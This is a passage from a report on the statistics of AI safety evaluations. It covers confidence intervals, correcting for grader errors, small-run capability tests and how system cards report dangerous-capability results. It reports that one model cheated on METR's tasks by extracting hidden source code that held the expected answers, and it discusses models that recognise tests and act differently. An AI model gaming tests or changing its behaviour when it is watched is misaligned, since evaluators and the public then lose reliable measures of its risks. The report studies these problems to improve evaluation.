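Results from the same template can still be correlated after pairing. Miller also gives a version of the clustered formula that uses the differences between the models' scores instead of the scores themselves. If those differences are as correlated within a template as the scores were (ρ = 0.5), the interval widens again to about −2.5 to 12.5. They may be less correlated, because pairing has already removed some of what the versions had in common.

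A developer who must report "a 95% confidence interval for the change" could report −1.5 to 11.5, −6 to 16, 0.7 to 9.3 or −2.5 to 12.5. The last is the most appropriate if the prompts come from templates and both models answered all of them. But developers have a reason to use the unpaired interval if they would rather not announce a rise, and to ignore the templates if they want to announce an improvement. Outsiders can't tell from the totals alone which interval is appropriate. Miller suggests publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever a report compares models.

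### When the grader makes mistakes

All of these intervals assume the grader's verdicts are correct. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers it passes. Suppose the grader in the example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It misses one harmful answer in ten and wrongly flags one harmless answer in twenty.

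False alarms matter more here because most answers are harmless. If the old model's true rate is 5.9%, about 12 of its 200 answers are harmful and the grader flags about 11 of them. It also flags about 9 of the 188 harmless answers, so almost half of the 20 flagged answers are false alarms.

The correction works backwards from this arithmetic. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the steps. The flagged rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

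flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old model this is (0.10 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 5.9%, and for the new model it is (0.15 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 11.8%. The new model's rate is now twice the old model's instead of 1.5 times, while the difference between them has grown only from 5 to 5.9 percentage points.

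The correction does not strengthen the evidence for a rise. If the grader's error rates are known exactly, it divides both the difference and its interval by 0.85. The original interval of −1.5 to 11.5 becomes about −1.7 to 13.5, which still includes zero. A developer could truthfully report that harmful answers had doubled, and a reader who saw only that ratio would think the correction had produced strong evidence of a rise.

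Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a grader's raw score is too high when the true rate is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above. For the grader in the example, the threshold is one third. Harmful answers are usually rare, so a test that counts them will tend to make a model look worse than it is. If the same grader marked dangerous tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, it would report 73%, making the model look less capable than it is.

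In practice developers must estimate the grader's error rates by having people mark a sample of the same answers, and that estimate has its own uncertainty. Lee and colleagues add it to the interval. The variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁ ] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the flagged rate, a is sensitivity, b is specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers that people checked. With 100 of each checked, the interval for the old model's true rate runs from 0% to about 13%. Roughly half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, which adding more prompts to the test wouldn't reduce. When harmful answers are rare, human checkers should therefore spend most of their time on harmless ones.

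The ratio is especially sensitive to error in the measured specificity. If specificity is measured as 95% on 100 answers, the true value could easily be 90% or 98%. At 98%, the corrected rates are about 9% and 15%, and the ratio is 1.6. At 90%, the old model's corrected rate is zero, so the ratio is undefined. The difference between the two rates changes little, because the same false alarm rate applies to both models.

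The formula can produce impossible results when too few answers have been checked. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation software, obtained negative rates in three of four cases for one catalogue, where its estimate of specificity was based on only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the same correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, set corrected rates to zero when the raw rate fell below the false-alarm rate. If a safety report did this, its reassuring 0% would need a note explaining that it came from the correction.

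The correction can also mislead when the grader's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose the new model writes longer refusals that discuss the dangerous topic, which lowers the grader's specificity to 0.90 for that model, compared with 0.95 for the old one. The new model's corrected rate is then 6.3%, barely above the old model's 5.9%, so the apparent doubling disappears.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. On a set of biology questions, applying one model's grader error rates to both models produced a high-confidence result in the wrong direction. He recommends checking the grader separately for each model and reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the denominator of the correction formula. As this value approaches zero, the grader does little better than guessing and the corrected rates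 become unstable. The value was 0.09 for one of the two models in the biology case.

Graders of harmful content seem prone to false alarms. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models refuse harmful requests, compared its grader with people on 500 answers. The grader flagged 43 of the 314 answers that people considered safe (a specificity of 86%) and missed 3 of the 186 that they considered unsafe (a sensitivity of 98%). The paper gives its false negative rate as 3 in 500, or 0.6%, but the usual definition divides by the 186 unsafe answers, which gives 1.6%. A reader needs to know the denominator before using an error rate in the formula.

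Maple and colleagues likewise found that language-model graders tended to flag safe answers as unsafe. They left one of their twelve jailbreaks out of the results because of a limitation in the grader. They also list the grader's behaviour as one possible reason why three models seemed safer under attack than without it.

### Three runs out of ten

Some safety tests are too long and expensive to run hundreds of times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer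 version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

The success rate doubled, but the exact 95% intervals are about 7% to 65% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about a quarter of the time. AISI had other evidence that the newer version was stronger. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before.

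An exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval comes directly from the probability of each possible number of completed runs. For a model that completed three runs, the lower end is the success rate that would produce three or more completions only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the success rate that would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

The usual formula instead relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Ten runs are too few for a close match, because a bell curve is smooth and symmetrical, while success counts are whole numbers and their distribution is lopsided near 0% or 100%. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be far from the true one. If a model's true success rate were 30%, intervals from the usual formula on ten runs would contain it only 84% of the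 time, not 95%. After two successes in ten, the interval would start at −5%.

Bowyer and colleagues measured the problem by simulating many tests with known true scores. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time on average. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of the observed one:

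Wilson interval = ( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

They consider the exact interval somewhat too wide, which is a smaller fault in a safety test than being too narrow.

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |
| 6 of 50 | 3% to 21% | 6% to 24% | 5% to 24% |
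| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7% | 0% to 7% |
| 20 of 200 | 6% to 14% | 7% to 15% | 6% to 15% |

The choice of formula hardly matters with 200 prompts, but with ten runs it matters a good deal.

In AISI's charts, the shaded band around each model's average progress through the network runs from the worst attempt to the best. A hurried reader could mistake it for a confidence interval, but a confidence interval tends to narrow as testers add attempts, while this band can only widen.

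Results with wide intervals can still be useful. Three completions prove that the model can carry out the attack, which may be all that a safety policy requires. The rate matters for estimating how often an attacker would succeed. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who can try five times has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 30% if the rate per attempt is 7%, and over 99% if the rate is 65%.

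### No successes at all

The usual formula fails when a model never gives a harmful answer, which is the result developers would most like to report. If a model gives no harmful answers to 50 prompts, p and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A bootstrap gives the same result, because resampling 50 zeros produces only zeros.

The exact calculation looks for the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced no harmful answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

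upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 50 prompts, this one-sided upper limit is 5.8%, or about 6% if estimated by dividing 3 by the number of prompts. The table gives 7% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. Both the one-sided and two-sided limits can correctly be labelled "95%", so a report has to specify which it uses.

A reader may conclude that the rate of harmful answers is probably below about 6%, but not that it is zero. The upper bound would be 26% after ten runs with no harmful answers, and 0.3% after 1,000. Related prompts and harmful answers that the grader misses both raise the bound. If the 50 prompts were ten templates with five versions each, and the correlation within each template (ρ) were 0.5, they would give about as much information as 17 independent prompts, and the bound would be roughly 16%. If the grader catches only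 90% of harmful answers, a bound of 5.8% on flagged answers becomes 6.5% on harmful ones.

### These questions or questions like them

An interval also depends on whether it describes accuracy on a test's fixed questions or on all questions like them, even though the average score estimates both. NIST draws this distinction, and *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives the full analysis behind it.

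Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so results vary from run to run. They also vary because some questions are harder than others. If a test has n questions and the model answers each one K times, the two variances are:

these questions: (run-to-run variance / K) / n

questions like them: (variance between questions + run-to-run variance / K) / n

The second interval is wider because it includes all the uncertainty in the first, plus the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test.

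Two extreme versions of the 200-prompt example show how much this can matter. Suppose the new model always gives harmful answers to the same 30 prompts and never to the other 170. Repeating the test would give 15% every time, so there is no uncertainty about its rate on these prompts, but the interval for its rate on similar prompts is still about 10% to 20%. Suppose instead that every prompt has a 15% chance of producing a harmful answer on each run. The prompts are then interchangeable, so the interval is about 10% to 20% for both these prompts and similar ones. The developer can tell these situations apart only by running the prompts more than once.

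Repeated runs can make the interval for these particular questions as narrow as the developer likes, but they do much less to narrow the interval for similar questions in general. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question four times instead of once halves the variance used for the second interval, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Some testers avoid run-to-run variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. In another of his examples, lowering the temperature raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

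Keller and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the two intervals: the usual formula, a method that makes proper use of repeated runs, and a statistical model that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. They tested these on simulated data and on real results from 22 leading models. They used three general benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test), none of which is a safety evaluation.

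On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar estimated scores but intervals of different widths. The usual formula gave the widest intervals for both kinds of accuracy, and the statistical model gave the narrowest for accuracy on similar questions. To produce these narrower intervals, the statistical model needs more assumptions about the data, some of which analysts can check.

The same analysis can show differences between tasks with similar average scores. According to NIST, the tested models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. On the table questions, their results were more consistent from run to run but varied more between questions. If these were hacking tasks, the table pattern would mean that an attacker could rely on the model for some jobs but not others, while the argument pattern would mean that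 trying again often works. The analysis also showed that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

Most safety decisions should use the wider interval, because attackers will not limit themselves to the developer's 200 prompts. The narrower interval is useful for checking, for example, whether an update fixed a particular list of known failures. Even the wider interval covers only sampling error, and only for prompts that resemble those in the test.

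AISI's ten attempts all took place on one simulated network, so the interval of 7% to 65% applies only to that network. For its larger set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI calculates uncertainty by resampling both the tasks and the runs, which accounts for chance in which tasks were included. Only six tasks in that set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. More runs on those six would add almost no information, so AISI needs more tasks of that length to measure how reliably the model completes them.

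## Which errors do these statistics leave out?

Adding prompts to a test narrows the confidence interval even when the test has a flaw that affects every prompt. Statisticians call the effect of such a flaw bias, which is the amount by which a test would miss the true value on average, however many times someone repeated it. Bias and sampling error combine like this:

typical total error = √( bias² + standard error² )

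Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of the requests that real attackers send. The test prompts are easier to refuse, so the test finds 15% on average, a bias of 5 percentage points. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 2.5 points and the typical total error is 5.6. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, but the typical total error is still 5.1.

The larger test is also more likely to mislead. About half of the 95% intervals from 200-prompt tests would contain the true rate of 20%, compared with about 1% of those from 1,000-prompt tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes a similar problem in language-model evaluation generally. Standard intervals ignore variation from prompt wording, model temperature and choice of grader, and Messing finds that this makes them less reliable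 as the amount of data grows.

### Question format

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. In 2025, OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, in which a model must pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

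Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling, so a better model could no longer score higher. The format may not explain the whole change, because OpenAI also used an early and slightly different set of questions. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. An interval around each 59% would have shown how much the scores might vary with other single-answer questions, but it would not have revealed the problem with the format.

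Test format can also distort comparisons between models and people. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they noted that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had. This difference makes the model look better relative to the experts, and recruiting more virologists would not correct it.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how answer format affects scores on safety benchmarks. Models scored 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias when they answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. They scored 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. A program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect differences in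 scoring as well as format. The direction of the gap varies by test, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction.

The study's main experiment, with 60,112 scored answers, also produced a narrow interval around an average that describes few of the models well. It tested software that splits a question into parts, sends them to several copies of a model and combines the replies. The software lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). On the sycophancy questions, however, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with the software and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The software had removed the answer options from most of the parts, so it was partly changing the test. The study's sole author used Claude Opus 4.6 to help build the tests, and he asks for an independent team to repeat the work.

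### Scoring rules

METR, a US nonprofit that tests advanced models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

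METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. If the attempts count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. A reader who saw only the first result would think 40 hours was a reasonable upper limit.

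None of the three rules is clearly correct. An attempt in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success treats exploiting a bug in a test as solving the task. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust. It instead concluded, from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

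METR's intervals cover more sources of error than many others. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, a METR staff member explains that they include the uncertainty from having only about 230 tasks, which is often a factor of two in either direction. But they can't correct for broken tasks. A January note from METR considers the 99% horizon, the length of task that a model can complete 99% of the time. If faults make 2% of the tasks impossible to pass, even a perfect model scores 98%, so its estimated 99% horizon is zero.

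The scoring method can also change ordinary safety results. Gringras used a language model as the judge, then checked how the results would have changed with a simpler program that looks for typical refusal wording. Using the simpler program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. The Rogan-Gladen correction for grader errors can't settle disputes over what should count as a safe answer.

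### The version tested and the effort put in

A model may score low on a test of dangerous knowledge because it lacks the knowledge or because its safeguards make it refuse. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions but refuses a random quarter of all questions, and the grader marks each refusal as wrong. The model will score about 60%, and adding questions will narrow the confidence interval around that score without moving it toward 80%.

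*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing them through a jailbreak, further training or theft of the model. Results with safeguards show how well the safeguards work against the attacks the testers tried. A capable model that reliably refuses harmful requests may be safe to offer through a controlled online service but not to release for anyone to download and modify. If a model has no dangerous abilities, weak refusals matter less for now, but the developer needs to fix them before building a more capable model.

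*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by the same researchers, illustrates why both results matter. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70% to 75% correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 45% correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied with 50%, and o1 and Gemini each complied with fewer than 15%. GPT-4o and o1 would look equally risky on knowledge scores alone, as would o1 and Gemini on compliance alone.

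The labels in reports can also be unreliable. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some models in its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails" even though they still refused requests. Readers would need the report to include the refusal rate to know how far the testers had removed the safeguards.

Weak elicitation can also make a model look less capable than it is. In an AISI-led study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger budgets of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) than published evaluations typically use. The larger budgets raised scores by about 12 points on average on difficult mathematics problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but by less than half a point on a medical benchmark. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving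 at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt.

Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed small budget may increasingly understate what models can do. Feedback also affected scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeated answers added about 25 points when the testers revealed whether each answer was right, and about 9 points when they didn't. Whether a test should give feedback depends on the danger being studied. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following advice about growing a virus may not find out for weeks.

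*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits elicitation details is a claim about only one test set-up. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to minimise under-elicitation and match the abilities of likely attackers. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' practices with this requirement, it found no mention of elicitation methods for five of them.

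### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, its results are a poor guide to how it behaves in real use. More runs don't help, because the same signs are present in every run. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which examined 37 openly available models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it observed the model reasoning about the test environment.

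The direction of this error is hard to predict. A model may refuse more often than it would in real use if it treats a prompt as a safety check, but it may try harder to answer if it treats the prompt as a test of its capabilities. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links the second interpretation to compliance with harmful requests, and therefore advises evaluators to report how often models interpret prompts in each way, instead of a single rate of test recognition.

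### Choosing what to publish

A developer can bias the reported result by choosing which figure to publish, even if every published figure is accurate. If a developer runs ten separate tests of 200 prompts each on a model whose true rate of harmful answers is 15%, chance alone will bring the lowest result down to about 11% on average. If the developer publishes only the lowest result, the 95% interval for that result will lie entirely below the true rate more than one time in five, compared with about one time in forty for a single test.

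The bias can be larger when the ten tests use different prompts, graders or token budgets, because the developer can then choose the most favorable method as well as the luckiest result. Messing warns that developers can also tune their models to exploit noise in a benchmark without improving real performance. The interval around the published score is the same however many other scores the developer left out.

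Selection can also happen after an outside evaluation. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If a developer used such a right only to block unwelcome findings, readers would see a biased selection of accurate results.

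### Published margins and real elections

Election polls offer a rare chance to measure how much error a published margin leaves out, because the vote later reveals the true figure. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) examined 4,221 polls from the last three weeks before 608 state-level US elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. It compared the Republican share of two-party support in each poll with the Republican share of the two-party vote.

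The typical polling error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins implied. Intervals from the usual formula should have contained the election result 95% of the time, but did so for only 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

Bias explains only part of the gap. Many pollsters weight the answers so that the sample resembles the electorate, but ignore the weights when they calculate the margin of error. For some leading polls, the correct standard error is about 30% larger than the one used, so the published margin is too small even as a measure of sampling error.

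Polls of the same election also tended to be wrong in the same direction, by about 2 points on average. Pollsters struggle to reach the same groups of people and use similar methods to guess who will vote, so averaging many polls doesn't remove the shared error. AI developers who use the same benchmark, question format and grader could similarly agree with one another and all be wrong.

A constant bias cancels out when pollsters track changes in support. Comparisons between AI models are less reliable because the bias can differ from one model to another. The gap between o3 and o1 did not show up on the single-answer virology test, and a small token budget may lower a new model's score more than an old one's.

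Doubling every margin would not solve the problem. In the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the polling study, a reader objected that bias doesn't usually shrink as the sample grows. A small, careful survey can therefore be more accurate, despite its larger margin, than a huge one that relies on volunteers. One of the study's authors agreed that twice the margin was a convenient summary and not a general rule.

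### When an incomplete interval is better than none

A supporter of required intervals can reply that an incomplete interval still helps readers more than a bare score, which is true when sampling error alone is large enough to undermine the conclusion. In the earlier hacking example, the interval around the 12% score extended past the 20% threshold, which gave the release committee enough reason to doubt the result.

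The reply is much weaker when a large test produces a narrow interval. If that interval had run from 11% to 13%, the committee might have felt confident, even though a larger token budget could have raised the score to 25%. Readers can use an interval to see when there are too few results to support a claim, but not to judge whether the test was good.

A rule that covers only sampling error may also encourage the wrong improvements. A developer with a fixed budget can narrow the published confidence interval by adding thousands of multiple-choice questions. Spending the same money on more realistic tasks or larger token budgets may reduce total error more, but the interval could stay the same or get wider.

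### Which errors can have a number

Pollsters can use errors from past elections to estimate how much error their margins leave out, and Shirani-Mehr and colleagues urge them to publish that estimate. AI evaluators rarely have anything like an election result to check against, but they can vary one feature of a test at a time and report how much the score changes.

| Source of error | Figures a report could give | What it would have to describe |
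|---|---|---|
| Question format | Score in each format | Which format is closer to real use |
| Scoring rule | Result under each reasonable rule | Why the developer prefers one |
| Prompt wording | Lowest and highest score across rewordings | How testers chose the rewordings |
| Safeguards | Scores with and without them; refusal rates | How testers removed them |
| Elicitation | Scores at several token budgets | Methods that testers did not try |
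| Test recognition | How often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, and in what terms | Recognition that leaves no written trace |
| Selective reporting | Number of tests run and number published | Reasons for leaving results out |

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve across token budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, readers can see that the test did not reach the model's limit. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, quotes NIST's warning that an analysis "may not statistically account for" the format of prompts. The researchers ask evaluators to report how results change with reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated technical faults.

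The lowest and highest results from such checks form a sensitivity range. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range across scoring rules runs from 11.3 to more than 270 hours. Unlike a 95% interval, a sensitivity range has no stated chance of containing the true value. Its width depends on which alternatives the testers try, so a developer could get a narrow range by comparing three nearly identical prompts.

A specification curve makes it harder to report only a convenient analysis, because it shows the result for every combination of a listed set of choices. Gringras listed 29 choices that could affect his results. His main curve combined the options for three of them into 18 versions of the analysis, and a broader curve covered 384 versions. Developers would have less room to pick convenient alternatives if they registered their list before running the test, but Gringras says this almost never happens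 in AI safety evaluation.

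## What do developers report now, and have the rules changed it?

In spring 2025, before the EU's duties or California's SB 53 applied, the most detailed system cards gave confidence intervals for some dangerous-capability tests and left them out for others. A September 2026 card from OpenAI does the same, although both sets of rules are now in force. Neither requires intervals, so the continued gaps don't show that a mandate for them would fail. Other parts of OpenAI's reporting have improved, but it is hard to tell whether the rules contributed.

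### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the voluntary standard for chemical and biological tests, offers a detailed way to score these documents. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how evaluators built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model scored, what to compare the score with, and how the developer interpreted the results. At most 23 criteria normally apply to a single test, because some are alternatives. For example, three criteria apply when people grade the answers and a different three when a model does.

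To write STREAM, the three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by one of their colleagues, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a late draft to score two real system cards, to see whether their scores would be similar. McCaslin and colleagues wanted the standard to require little more work than careful testing already does, and adjusted it after hearing from the companies. That makes STREAM easier to adopt but limits how much it can require of developers whose testing is weak.

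For partial credit on uncertainty, a developer must give a suitable measure alongside the score, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level. Full credit also requires the number of runs, and the uncertainty must appear in the text, in a table or in a clearly labelled graph. If the developer compares the model with people, full credit also requires uncertainty for the human scores.

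The criterion doesn't require developers to state whether an interval covers only the questions in the test or similar questions as well. In STREAM's own model answer, an invented AI model averages 47.3% over 10 runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between runs alone would produce almost the same interval (1.96 × 8.2/√10 ≈ 5.1 points on either side), so the interval seems to ignore the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. A developer who copied the example would get full credit for an interval that is usually too narrow for safety decisions.

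STREAM is also lenient about automated graders. A developer gets partial credit for stating whether anyone checked the grader against people or another model, even if nobody did. Full credit requires a measure of agreement, such as a correlation, or a brief explanation of why there was no check. A developer could therefore get full credit without reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which readers need to correct the score. A correlation can't replace them, because if a grader gives every answer one point more than an expert would, its scores will correlate perfectly with the expert's and still be wrong.

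### Three system cards from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three assessors had helped to write STREAM, which came out after the cards did. For most tests, two of them scored the card independently, but only one person initially assessed the Gemini card. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases, and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

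Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more cards, and eight of those were met fully for at least one test. No card met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing elicitation, and specifying what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The cards met a much smaller share of the criteria for individual tests than in the combined total. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The highest counts for any single test were 11 of 23 in the Claude card and 5 of 19 in the Gemini card. Length was a poor guide to completeness. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Claude card was 122 pages long, with 36 pages on evaluations of the most serious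 risks.

All three cards included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google gave labelled confidence intervals for Gemini's scores but no human baseline, so readers couldn't compare the model with virologists. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no intervals, so readers couldn't tell how much of the gap between the model and the virologists might be due to chance.

Knowing both the expert scores and the margin of error can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest step forward. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the results of six tests, the model outscored the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

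These figures cover a short period in 2025 and probably overstate how well the industry reports. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open about such tests, because some others had published no card for their leading model or had said too little about biology to assess. They also left out uplift studies and expert attempts to misuse a model, which STREAM doesn't yet cover.

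### One system card from September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how one of the three companies reports now. This section covers only a few of the card's tests, and Anthropic's and Google's current cards may be better or worse.

Astra scored 55.78% on OpenAI's 322-question virology test, in which a model gets credit on a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The card compares this score with the 22.1% average of 36 virology experts. OpenAI treats a score of about 31%, its estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile, as a sign that a model may have a worrying level of skill.

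The text gives neither an interval for this score nor the number of times the model took the test. It was probably more than once, because 55.78% of 322 is 179.6, and all-or-nothing marking would give a whole number of correct answers in a single run. An average over five runs would fit. The omission hardly matters here, since the 95% interval from 322 independent questions would be about 50% to 61%, far above the threshold.

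OpenAI uses three other tests to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. It reports two scores for each test because Astra refused many of the questions. The higher score counts every refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. The table shows Wilson intervals calculated from OpenAI's scores and question counts, as if each question were independent and the model had answered it once.

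| Test | Questions | OpenAI's threshold | Score (95% interval) | Score counting refusals as successes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 56% (50% to 61%) | 63% (58% to 68%) |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41% (33% to 51%) | 45% (36% to 55%) |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63% (51% to 74%) | 90% (80% to 95%) |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48% (41% to 56%) | 63% (56% to 71%) |

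The published protocols are the only test on which both of Astra's scores were below the threshold. But if refusals count as successes, the interval for that test reaches 55%, just above the 54% threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because it comes from the scores of 19 scientists, and the top fifth of that group is only about four people.

On the hands-on knowledge test, the treatment of refusals matters more than sampling error. The score is clearly below the threshold if refusals count as failures and above it if they count as successes. SecureBio, which also tested Astra before release, excluded refused questions from its calculation. Excluding them from OpenAI's hands-on test would give about 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, with an interval from 73% to 94% that includes the threshold. A rule that required only an interval would allow any of these three calculations.

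The fourth test's 156 questions come from 52 protocols, three from each, so the answers are probably not independent. If the correlation within a protocol were 0.5, the interval for the lower score would widen to about 38% to 59%, still just above the threshold.

Better statistics would have made the evidence easier to check, but they would not have changed OpenAI's decision. As a precaution, OpenAI classified Astra as "High" risk in biology, the category that requires stronger safeguards, after the model passed three of the four thresholds with refusals counted as successes.

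Intervals matter more when a low score is the reason for not taking stricter precautions. OpenAI used four other tests to decide whether Astra was at the "Critical" level, which includes being able to help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, so OpenAI kept it at "High".

In one of these tests, the model predicts how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell will package. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, and Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. If the variants are independent, sampling error gives an interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.57, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. But the model can write and run its own code for the task, so it might take a different approach on another attempt and score much higher or lower. The text doesn't include the number of attempts.

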